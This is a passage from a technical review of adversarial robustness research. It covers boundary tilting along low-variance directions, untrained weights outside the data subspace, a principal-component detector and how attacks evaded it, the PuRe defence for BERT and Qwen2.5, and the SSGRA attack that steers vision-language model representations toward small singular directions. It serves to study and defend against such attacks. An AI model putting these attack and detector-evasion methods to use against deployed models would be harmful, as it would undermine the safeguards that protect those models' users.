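Deletion experiments test how a direction affects the network's output on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can also move an input along directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary. Researchers have suspected since at least 2016 that adversarial perturbations rely on such directions. Their argument concerns the variance of the data rather than the gain of a weight matrix.

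### Tilting a decision boundary

A linear classifier picks a class by the sign of a score, and the inputs that score zero form its decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that this boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary, with almost no loss of accuracy, and that the tilt brings the boundary close to every example.

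Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. One class has x₁ = −1 and the other has x₁ = 1, and in both classes x₂ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ makes no mistakes, and an attacker has to move an input by more than 1 to change its predicted class. The score x₁ + 100x₂ works just as well on the data, because 100x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and a mistake would require an input ten standard deviations from the mean. But an attacker can now change the predicted class of the input (1, 0) by lowering x₂ by 0.0101, which makes the score 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the necessary perturbation is about a hundred times smaller.

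Random noise of the same length would rarely have this effect in a space with thousands of dimensions, because very little of it would fall along x₂. This explanation fits what Szegedy and colleagues observed, that classifiers tolerate much more random noise than adversarial perturbation.

Tanay and Griffin also calculated the cost of tilting when the data follow a normal distribution with no gap between the classes. Let r be the standard deviation along the direction of tilt divided by the standard deviation along the other direction. Tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ changes the class of a fraction

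(1/π)[arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

of the inputs. With variances of 1 and one millionth, r is 0.001, and a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2 per cent of inputs. If the variance along the direction of tilt is exactly zero, no tilt below 90 degrees changes any of them.

One experiment tested whether trained classifiers tilt their boundaries along directions in which the data hardly vary. It used linear support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The angle between each classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation (a penalty that favours simple boundaries) and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. The weakly regularised classifiers fitted the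 training data almost perfectly by tilting along low-variance directions, and small perturbations that looked like noise could fool them.

The tilt got worse when Tanay and Griffin whitened the images, which gives every principal component the same variance. Whitening amplified rounding errors in components that should have been empty, and these errors came to dominate the classifier. Its test error was still only 1.5 per cent, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its classifications.

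Without this rescaling, the support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the training data do not vary, since such directions can't help to fit the data. Overfitting therefore explains tilts along directions of low variance, but not zero variance.

### Why gradient descent leaves some directions untrained

Because neural networks start from random weights, they can be sensitive even to directions in which the data do not vary at all. For one training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights wᵢ of first-layer neuron i is δᵢx, where δᵢ is the gradient with respect to that neuron's total input. Each update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in some subspace, so do all the updates, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

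If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the weights that multiply it never receive a gradient and don't affect the network's output on those images. When an attacker brightens the pixel, these weights, which are still random, start to affect the output.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their network has d inputs and m hidden neurons and computes

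N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0),

with the sign of N(x) as the predicted class. The theorem assumes that:

- the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, which leaves ℓ dimensions without data;
- the first-layer weights start as independent normal numbers with variance 1/d;
- the output weights uᵢ are fixed at ±1/√m, with random signs;
- gradient descent, ordinary or stochastic, trains only the first layer.

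For an input in the data subspace that activates k of the m neurons, they bound the length of the gradient of N in the ℓ dimensions without data. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

| Training | Gradient perpendicular to the data |
|---|---|
| Standard starting weights | at least √(kℓ/2md) |
| Starting weights with standard deviation β | at most β√(2kℓ/m) |
| Standard start, T steps of size η with L2 penalty λ | at most (1 − ηλ)ᵀ √(2kℓ/md) |

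In the last row, the superscript T is the number of steps.

Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have d = 3072. If they filled only 340 dimensions and activated half the neurons, the first bound would be about 0.47. If the network stayed linear nearby, a perturbation of length 2.1 would then be enough to reduce an output of 1 to zero. By comparison, an input whose coordinates are around 1 has a length of about 55.

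A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the network may bend before the output changes sign. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that one exists, with length at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. Up to its sign, the same direction works for every input in the subspace.

This second result requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which the paper describes as a limitation of the proof technique. For 3072-dimensional inputs, this condition allows at most eight hidden neurons, and with eight neurons the data can span at most about 340 dimensions. If a quarter of the neurons are active and oppose the prediction, the bound on the perturbation's size for an output of 1 is about 48, only slightly less than the length of the input vector. The theorem is more informative about how vulnerability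 grows with dimension than about the size of perturbations in a particular network.

### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

Both remedies in the table shrink the untrained part of the weights. Starting with β = 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d lowers the upper bound on the gradient to 1/√d, or 0.018 for 3072 inputs. An L2 penalty multiplies the untrained part by 1 − ηλ at every step, and the data produce no gradient to offset this shrinkage. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the untrained part falls to 61 per cent of its starting size after 10,000 steps and to 0.7 per cent after 100,000. Much of it may therefore remain after a short training run with a weak penalty.

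Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits projected onto 32 principal components, dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. They then attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent. Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace.

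*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) extends part of this to networks with more layers, giving an upper bound on adversarial vulnerability that depends on the size of the starting weights and the number of passes through the training data. A looser bound doesn't show that a network is more vulnerable, so the bound is less direct evidence for the effect of starting weights than the experiments are.

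Real images don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3072 principal components hold 95 per cent of the variance, and in the MNIST digits 153 of 784 do. Most of the remaining components hold a little variance, so gradient descent trains the weights along them, but slowly. Whether the theorem extends to data on curved surfaces is an open problem. The optimiser also matters, because Adam, which is standard for language models, rescales the update of each weight separately, so its updates can leave the span of the training inputs.

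### Directions without data can have large gains

The theorem concerns directions along which the data don't vary, but it doesn't imply that their singular values are small. Suppose a first layer has 1000 inputs and 4000 neurons, and the data fill 200 dimensions. If the starting weights have variance 1/1000, the gain along a typical direction is √(4000/1000) = 2. Random-matrix theory puts the gains in the 800 dimensions without data between about 1.1 and 2.9. Gradient descent without a penalty leaves these gains unchanged, but it may reduce the gain along a direction with plenty of data to 0.1 because the task requires it. Truncation by singular value would then tend to delete the learned direction and keep the 800 random ones.

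An L2 penalty would eventually shrink the 800 gains towards zero, and truncation would then remove them. Once they had shrunk that far, an attacker could do little with them.

Data-aware compression doesn't reliably block these perturbations either. Whitened truncation restricts a layer's output but not its input, so a perturbation outside the data subspace still produces an output. If the untrained weights are random, a fraction k/m of that output's squared length remains on average, where k is the rank kept and m is the number of outputs. Blocking such perturbations completely would require projecting the layer's input onto the data subspace before multiplying by the weights. A test of perturbations perpendicular to the data therefore can't replace a test of attacks guided by the small singular directions of the weights.

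### A detector based on low-ranked principal components

If attacks move images along directions in which clean images hardly vary, a defender should be able to detect the attacks by measuring images along those directions. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, tested this on three image datasets. The detector whitens an image and computes the variance of its coefficients on the lowest-ranked components, starting from the 700th of 784 for MNIST, the 2500th of 3072 for CIFAR-10, and the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are larger. It classifies the image as adversarial if this variance is high.

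The table shows the probability, in per cent, that an adversarial image scores higher than a clean one. Guessing would give 50.

| Dataset | Attack in one large step | Attack in many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100.0 | 92.4 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by requiring each adversarial image to have a typical coefficient variance. Their search found no such image for MNIST and failed for 92 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. They warned that later attacks might get past the detector.

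*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that adversarial examples can evade a detector that uses the low-ranked principal components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result and traced it to the border of the images, where pixels are nearly always black. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of border pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so any attack that slightly brightens the border stands out. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they used a stronger attack and found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. An attacker who knows about the detector can also restrict the perturbation to the higher-ranked components, and Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples that escaped detection this way.

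These examples show that a classifier can be vulnerable along directions in which the data vary a lot. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failed search showed only the limits of their attack.

### Removing the low-variance components from the input

Carlini and Wagner also examined a defence that keeps only the leading principal components of each image. They trained 26 fully connected networks on the MNIST digits, using between 9 and 784 components. The most robust network used 25 components, and fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as large as fooling the network that used all 784. But almost any convolutional network with no defence was more robust than this one. Training a convolutional network on images projected onto the leading components did not make it more robust.

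The theorem may explain this difference. A fully connected first layer has separate weights for each border pixel, and these may stay random if the border is always black. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at the border and in the centre, so they still receive gradients. Carlini and Wagner did not test this explanation.

Low-variance directions can also contain information that makes a classifier robust. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies less but distinguishes birds from insects in these cases too. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. The classifier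 may reach full accuracy while relying too little on beaks, which leaves its boundary too close to some of the data.

In this example, deleting the low-variance direction would make the classifier worse, and training longer makes it more robust. Haldar and colleagues report large gains in robustness from long training and from second-order optimisers, which adjust the step to the curvature of the loss in each direction. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, benefited less. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, however, warns that more passes through the training data reduce robustness. The two findings may apply to different networks, so the length of training is worth testing for each model.

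### Measuring where the perturbations lie

A more direct approach is to compute minimal perturbations and see which components make them up. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, did this for convolutional networks on four small-image tasks. For each task, Mouton took the models with the best, median and worst test accuracy and searched for the point on the decision boundary nearest to each of 10,000 images. Mouton measured distance with the L2 norm, so the results can't be due to an L∞ budget allowing longer perturbations in some directions than in others.

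Mouton wrote each perturbation as a sum of principal components, took the absolute values of the coefficients, and calculated each component's share of the total.

| Principal components | Share of data variance | Role in the perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Top | first 70% | under about 1% of the total |
| Middle | next 29% | largest share per component |
| Lowest | last 1% | small share each, usually 40–80% together |

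The perturbations clearly have little weight on the top components, but they aren't concentrated on the lowest ones either. The components in the lowest group have a large combined share because there are so many of them.

Summing absolute coefficients also makes the lowest group of components look more important than subspace share would. Suppose a perturbation has coefficients of 1 on each of 100 middle components and 0.05 on each of the 2500 lowest. The lowest group then has 56 per cent of the summed coefficients but only 6 per cent of the squared length. Mouton's figures therefore can't be compared directly with subspace shares.

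The distributions were similar for most models trained on the same task, which may help explain why a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. The worst model differed somewhat in three of the four tasks. The experiments used networks of about 2 to 12 layers on small images and examined the components of the pixels, so they don't show which components of a deeper layer's activations an attack uses, or whether the pattern holds for language models.

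### Adversarial training

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, removes the tilt along low-variance directions. As evidence, it reports that adversarial examples for networks trained this way lie closer to natural images. If the conjecture is right, the training attacks should cover the low-variance directions. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) compared three ways of dividing protection among principal components. Protecting them equally, or in inverse proportion to their variance, appeared to work well in a simple experiment on real data.

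*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) provides related evidence from larger classifiers. It estimated the effective number of dimensions of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. Among a selection of ImageNet classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, which also lay further from random noise images. This is consistent with robust networks being more sensitive to changes that move an image away from natural ones, but a correlation across models with different designs can't establish the cause.

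### A defence that removes the top component

Defences that "remove principal components" don't always remove the low-variance ones. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove the largest component of a language model's representations. Their method, PuRe, collects the final-layer vectors of a sentence's n tokens as the rows of a matrix X, finds its first right singular vector v₁, and replaces X with

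X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.

This step of PuRe deletes v₁, the direction along which the squared projections of a sentence's token vectors have the largest sum. The formula doesn't subtract the average token vector first, so v₁ may largely reflect what the tokens have in common instead of how they vary. Each sentence has its own v₁, which is a singular direction of the activations. PuRe truncates no weight matrix. It then combines the token vectors using attention that has no trainable weights, and averages the results. The whole model goes through ordinary fine-tuning with these steps in place.

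Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested it on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, against three attacks that replace words or change their spelling. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 91.2 | 12.6 | 36.6 | 22.3 |
| BERT, PuRe | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |
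| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, PuRe | 91.4 | 9.1 | 34.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, PuRe removing the top three | 91.2 | 13.2 | 39.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5, PuRe removing the top five | 87.6 | 13.7 | 39.3 | 23.6 |

The gains for BERT were large, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only about one point. On Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text, removing one component helped only against TextFooler. Removing three helped against all three attacks, while removing five lowered ordinary accuracy by several more points and brought little further gain. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that perturbations in such models spread over more components.

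The three attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and ran with their default settings. None was designed to get around PuRe, so these results don't show how well it would resist an informed attacker like the one who defeated the principal-component detector.

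## Testing whether adversarial inputs use the small singular directions of the weights

Boundary tilting concerns directions in which the data hardly vary, whereas the small singular directions of a weight matrix are those the matrix barely amplifies. A perturbation along one of them should fade, so an attacker with a fixed budget would seem better off using almost any other direction.

Suppose a layer has gains of 10, 1 and 0.1 along three singular directions. A perturbation of length 0.3 changes the output by 3 if it lies along the first direction, but by only 0.03 if it lies along the third. An input of length 1 along the first direction gives an output of length 10, and rotating that input to the third direction shrinks the output to length 0.1.

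An attack can exploit a small singular direction in two ways. It can hide a perturbation by changing the input a lot where the layer hardly responds. Or it can make the layer lose the signal by moving the representation out of the directions that the layer amplifies, so that little of it gets through. Only the second directly explains why a model would fail.

### Hiding a perturbation

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, moved an image of a handwritten 0 a distance of 20 along the smallest singular direction of a fully connected network. This changed the picture drastically, since the longest possible vector for a 28 by 28 image has length 28, but the network's confidence that it showed a 0 stayed at 0.999. The confidence was still 0.916 after they clipped the pixels to their legal range, which pushes part of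 the change into other directions.

Here the image changes visibly but the prediction stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Singh and colleagues still consider this a fault because the model remains confident about an image that no longer looks like the original.

A matrix with n inputs and m outputs, where n is larger than m, has at least n − m perpendicular input directions with a gain of exactly zero. Changes along these directions, which together span the matrix's null space, do not affect the output. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured this space in the first layer of pretrained vision transformers, which turns each square image patch into a vector. The last column below gives the average share of a random perturbation's squared length that falls in the null space.

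| Model and patch size | Inputs | Outputs | Null-space dimensions | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny, 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 75% |
| ViT-small, 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 50% |
| ViT-base, 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, 32 × 32 | 3072 | 768 | 2304 | 75% |
| ViT-large, 16 × 16 | 768 | 1024 | 0 | 0% |

Noise in this null space does not change the prediction for any image, provided no pixel has to be clipped, so it cannot help make the model fail. An attack under an L∞ budget may still put a large part of its perturbation there, because pushing every pixel to its limit uses no extra budget. Finding half of a perturbation in the null space of ViT-small would therefore not show that the perturbation is concentrated there.

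The same problem comes up inside a transformer. With a widening factor of 4, three quarters of the down matrix's input directions have zero gain, so its "bottom ten" singular directions are an arbitrary choice from thousands with zero gain.

### How a layer can lose the signal

In the example, turning the input from the first direction to the third takes a change of length √2 ≈ 1.41, nearly five times the perturbation of 0.3. A small image perturbation can cause such a turn only in a deeper layer, after earlier layers have amplified it.

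A partial turn does much less damage. If a share p of the input's squared length moves from the first direction to the third, the output's length is

√(100(1 − p) + 0.01p).

Moving half of the squared length reduces the output only from 10 to 7.1. Halving the output requires moving 75 per cent, and reducing it to 1 requires moving about 99 per cent.

Nearly all of this loss comes from removing the component along the first direction. In a purely linear layer, adding a component along the third direction has almost no effect. Normalisation changes that, because it rescales the whole vector to a standard length before many of a transformer's matrices. If an attack adds a component of length 10 along the third direction to the original input of length 1, normalisation shrinks the original component to about 0.1, and the layer's output falls from 10 to about 1. Entropy neurons lower a language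 model's confidence in much the same way.

Information that one matrix attenuates, even heavily, can still reach later blocks, because a transformer block adds its output to its input.

### An attack guided by the small directions

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack built around signal loss and tests it on three models that answer questions about images: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) and LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion). In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts the vectors to the width of the language model, and the language model writes the reply.

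Their measure is the subspace share. For each token's vector h entering a matrix, they compute

Σ (vⱼ·h)² / ‖h‖²

over the k smallest singular directions vⱼ, then average over the tokens. In a layer with 4096 inputs, a random vector would have a share of 0.24 per cent in ten directions.

The attack, SSGRA (spectral subspace guided representation attack), searches for a small change to the image that raises this share at selected layers. It can also have a second objective, which is to make the internal representations less similar to those of the clean image. Tuning removed this second objective on Qwen2.5-VL, so the results there come only from steering towards the small directions.

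The researchers showed each model clean and attacked versions of ImageNet photographs, asked what was in them, and compared its replies. They used 100 photographs for each combination of model, attack and budget, with seven L∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are between 0.5 and 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, much less than the common budget of 8 steps (8/255).

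They used two scores to compare the replies with and without the attack. BERTScore compares their meaning, using a language model's representations of the words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both replies contain in the same order. Lower scores mean the attack changed the reply more. Neither score checks whether the clean reply was right, so the results measure disruption, not robust accuracy.

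The experiments compared SSGRA with six other attacks. BSA, FDA and SSPA push internal representations away from the clean ones, and DRA makes them more uniform. CE raises the loss on the model's output, and EGA makes the output more uncertain. The scores below are for the largest budget. Added degradation is how much lower SSGRA's score is than the strongest baseline's, as a percentage of the baseline's score, at the budget where that percentage is largest.

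| Model | BERTScore, best baseline → SSGRA | ROUGE-L, best baseline → SSGRA | Largest added degradation (BERTScore, ROUGE-L) | Budgets at which SSGRA alone scored lowest (BERTScore, ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.845 → 0.724 | 0.199 → 0.010 | 19.7%, 95.6% | 7 of 7, 7 of 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.875 → 0.816 | 0.291 → 0.236 | 7.5%, 18.9% | 6 of 7, 6 of 7 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.847 → 0.849 | 0.228 → 0.221 | 0.7%, 3.1% | 4 of 7, 2 of 7 |

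The effect on Qwen2.5-VL is large at every budget. Even the smallest added degradation was 7.9 per cent in BERTScore and 30.5 per cent in ROUGE-L. (The paper gives a maximum of 97.93 per cent for ROUGE-L, but the two scores behind that figure, 0.232 and 0.028, work out at 87.9 per cent.)

SSGRA has no clear advantage on Gemma 3. Other attacks did better at several budgets in the paper's tables, although its text describes SSGRA as consistently the strongest attack on this model. At the smallest budget, CE reduced ROUGE-L to 0.289, while SSGRA reduced it only to 0.407. Where SSGRA had the lower BERTScore, the difference was 0.001 to 0.006. The standard error of each average is about 0.003, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

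The replies also differ in kind. Qwen2.5-VL responded to a coastal scene with meaningless text, which one might expect if the language model received hardly any usable signal. LLaVA-1.5 described an ambulance as an unrelated car crash, and Gemma 3 described a flower as green slime. Signal loss alone doesn't explain why a model would give a specific wrong answer.

### Comparing the bottom directions with the top

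Steering a representation towards any few directions removes information from the others, so the attack could have worked even if the small gains didn't matter. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested this by steering the attack on Qwen2.5-VL towards the largest singular directions instead. This caused only minor degradation, which is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of directions matters.

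A comparison with random or middle singular directions would also have been useful. If steering towards the middle directions did as much damage, the cause would be leaving the top directions rather than entering the bottom ones.

The choice of layers also complicates the comparison. The researchers tried each layer separately on a small validation set and kept those where the attack was strongest. This is a reasonable way to build an attack, but the results don't show how vulnerable a typical layer is. It also gave SSGRA a kind of tuning that most of the baselines lack. If the top-direction version used layers picked for the bottom-direction version, it was also at a disadvantage. The margin on Qwen2.5-VL looks too large to come from tuning alone, but tuning might explain the smaller margins on LLaVA-1.5.

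### Drift towards small directions without steering

An attack that doesn't refer to singular directions can also move representations towards the small singular directions. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran BSA on 100 images and measured the subspace share in the ten smallest and ten largest singular directions before and after the attack. At the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward blocks, the share in the smallest directions rose, while the share in the largest stayed the same or fell. The attention layers showed no such trend.

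They suggest that attention is different because its transformations are more complex. There may be a simpler reason in models whose attention heads share keys and values. The key and value matrices in these models have fewer outputs than inputs, so by the paper's definition their ten smallest directions are again an arbitrary sample from a large null space. Gate and up matrices have more outputs than inputs, so they don't have this problem.

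In a further experiment on Gemma 3, they attacked one block at a time and tracked the share during the search. It rose gradually for the smallest singular directions and hardly changed for the largest. They present trajectories for two images, both from the first block of the language model.

These measurements concern the whole representation, not the change that the attack made to it, so they support signal loss more than hiding. To test whether the perturbation itself lies in the small directions, one would subtract the clean representation from the attacked one and compute the share of the difference that lies in those directions.

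A rise in the share doesn't show that attacks target small directions either. Suppose a clean representation has 0.05 per cent of its squared length in the ten smallest of 4096 directions and 20 per cent in the ten largest. Adding a random change as long as the representation itself would, on average, raise the share in the smallest directions to about 0.15 per cent and lower the share in the largest to about 10 per cent. Any change that disrupts a representation moves both shares towards the 0.24 per cent expected by chance. Xu's experiments on the unembedding compared each change with random ones of equal length, and the same control would help here.

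Where clean representations already vary a lot along the small directions, as Xu found just before the unembedding, a random change would instead lower the bottom share. A rise above the clean level would then be better evidence that adversarial changes use the small directions more than random changes do.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a similar drift without an attack. The paper tested small classifiers, trained on clean images, on rotated and noisy ones. As the images differed more from the training data, a smaller share of their representations lay in the top singular directions of the weights, and the outputs of the later layers shrank. The constant terms that each layer adds then dominated, which moved the prediction towards the best guess possible without seeing the input.

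That paper lists adversarial inputs among the exceptions to this pattern of predictions. A classifier that has lost its signal should make uncertain predictions, but adversarial examples often make classifiers confidently wrong. The paper also measured the length of each layer's output, which signal loss has to reduce. If the bottom share rose from 0.2 to 1 per cent and the rest of the vector kept its proportions, the output would shorten by less than half a per cent.

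### Counting matrices with a tiny singular value

To explain why the attack worked better on some models, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues counted the matrices whose smallest singular value falls below various thresholds. For a threshold of 0.001, the results were:

| Model | Matrices below 0.001 | Share of matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61 of 245 | 24.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57 of 206 | 27.7% |
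| Gemma 3 | 27 of 221 | 12.2% |

They attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to the model having the highest proportion of such directions, but LLaVA-1.5 has a higher percentage at every threshold in their table. The table also counts matrices with at least one tiny singular value, so a matrix with one counts the same as a matrix with a thousand. It therefore does not measure the size of the subspace that an attack could use.

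Square matrices have tiny singular values even before training. In a random 4096 by 4096 matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.02, the smallest is typically about 0.0002, well under the threshold. The counts in the table may reflect little else. They match the number of square matrices in the three architectures, if the tally includes the matrices that mix the outputs of the attention heads:

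- Qwen2.5-VL has 32 of these in its image encoder and 28 in its language model, plus one square matrix in the projector, which makes 61.
- LLaVA-1.5 has 24, 32 and one, which makes 57.
- Gemma 3 has 27 in its image encoder. The corresponding matrices in its language model aren't square.

If this reading is right, Gemma 3 has a lower percentage because of the shapes of its matrices, not because training left it with fewer weak directions. The table would then be no reason to expect the attack to work less well on Gemma 3.

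### Gradients lost in ill-conditioned layers

Small singular values can also make an attack fail. Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss from the output back to the image, and on the way back each layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of its weight matrix:

Wᵀg = Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·g)vᵢ.

Backpropagation through a layer multiplies the part of the gradient along uᵢ by the gain σᵢ. A gain of 0.1 at each of four layers reduces that part to a ten-thousandth of its original size. The attack then makes poor progress, and its results overstate the model's robustness.

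Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found this kind of false robustness in networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Under projected gradient descent with 20 random restarts, an ordinary VGG-16 image classifier had a robust accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10, while one with binary weights kept 38.5 per cent. But perturbations computed on the ordinary network worked better against the binary network than those computed directly on it. A direct attack has more information, so it should do at least as well unless its gradients are misleading.

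They then changed the softmax temperature, which leaves every predicted class unchanged. At the right temperature, attacks on the binary networks succeeded almost every time.

This remedy suggests that small singular values were not the main obstacle. Changing the temperature scales all the gains equally, so it can't strengthen a weak direction relative to the others. It can help when the network is so confident that the loss gradient vanishes at the output, which Gupta and Ajanthan identify as the other possible cause.

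Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025), in *ALMA*, took up the problem for autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it. The current version of the work calls their attack GRILL. Instead of maximising only the distortion of the output, O, it maximises O × S, where S is the summed distortion of the intermediate layers. The gradient of this product is

S∇O + O∇S.

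If the gradient of O vanishes in a weak layer, the second term can still reach the image from the layers before it.

The GRILL paper tested its attack on five autoencoders, using one perturbation for all images. The table shows how much more GRILL distorted the outputs than the strongest earlier attack did. The last column covers models with a defence that adjusts the compressed code, and the attacks on those models took the defence into account.

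| Autoencoder | Small singular values | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | near zero in many layers | 38–57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | near zero mainly in the last encoder layer | 14–16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | none extremely small | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | none extremely small | about the same | up to 78% |
| MAE | none extremely small | about the same | no gain |

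Without a defence, the gains are largest where near-zero values are most common. Gradients from the earlier attacks on NVAE and DiffAE also clustered near zero during the search, while those from GRILL were larger and more spread out. This is good evidence that these two models are less robust than they appeared under the earlier attacks.

It is weaker evidence that small singular values were the cause. TC-VAE is an exception even without a defence, and β-VAE gains a lot with one. Also, a near-zero singular value blocks only the part of the gradient along its own direction. In the layer with gains of 10, 1 and 0.1, a gradient spread evenly over the three output directions becomes 5.8 times longer when it is backpropagated through the layer. A gradient vanishes only if it lies mostly along weak directions, and we can't tell whether it does from the smallest singular value.

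SSGRA may benefit from the same shortcut as GRILL. It measures the representation just before each selected matrix, so its gradient doesn't pass through that matrix or any later one. This could help explain its advantage over CE and EGA, which start from the output, but not its advantage over BSA, which also works on intermediate layers.

The transfer test is an easy precaution for anyone evaluating a compressed model. If perturbations computed on the original model fool the compressed one more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack has missed perturbations that work, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

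### Training with a lower condition number

None of these attacks shows how changing a model's small singular values would affect its vulnerability. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that controlling the near-zero values might improve robustness, but they didn't remove or enlarge any to test this.

The nearest experiments change the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. For a square matrix with condition number κ and no zero singular values,

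‖δy‖/‖y‖ ≤ κ ‖δx‖/‖x‖,

where δx is a change to the input x and δy is the resulting change to the output y. With gains of 10 and 0.1, κ is 100. The bound is reached when the input lies along the weak direction and the perturbation lies along the strong one. An input of length 1 then gives an output of 0.1, and a perturbation of 0.01 changes that output by another 0.1. In this worst case, the small direction carries the signal and the attack uses a top direction.

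Singh and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the condition number low and measured accuracy under a one-step attack. These are their results for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.2.

| Training | Highest condition number of any layer | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6 | 19.0% |
| Ordinary with penalty | 3.7 | 38.5% |
| Adversarial | 121.8 | 92.1% |
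| Adversarial with penalty | 23.5 | 97.4% |

The penalty helped in both cases. But adversarial training by itself raised the condition number sevenfold and improved accuracy far more than the penalty did, so a high condition number doesn't make a network fragile. The last row is also suspect, because that network's accuracy rose from 96.6 to 97.9 per cent as the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.3. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and the attack must have missed perturbations that work.

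Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, report better robustness in heavily pruned image classifiers after limiting both the condition number and the overall size of the weights during adversarial training. This result can't be attributed to the small singular values, because they changed both quantities together and the condition number also depends on the largest singular value. They also note that a matrix without full rank has an infinite condition number. Every truncated matrix lacks full rank, so the condition number can't distinguish a safe truncation from a harmful one.

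Liu and colleagues instead improved robustness by enlarging the set of changes that a vision transformer ignores. They searched for noise that hardly affected the model's output when added inside the network, then fine-tuned the model on data with such noise added. The model became more robust to both adversarial perturbations and natural image corruptions. The set of ignored changes is a property of the whole non-linear encoder, so it isn't the same as the small singular directions of any one matrix. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing weak responses would improve robustness.

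A direct test on Qwen2.5-VL would be to raise the smallest singular values of the gate and up matrices to the middle of the spectrum, check that replies to clean images stay the same, and rerun the attacks. The control would be to raise an equal number of randomly chosen singular values by the same amounts.

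## Testing whether adversarial inputs use the large singular directions

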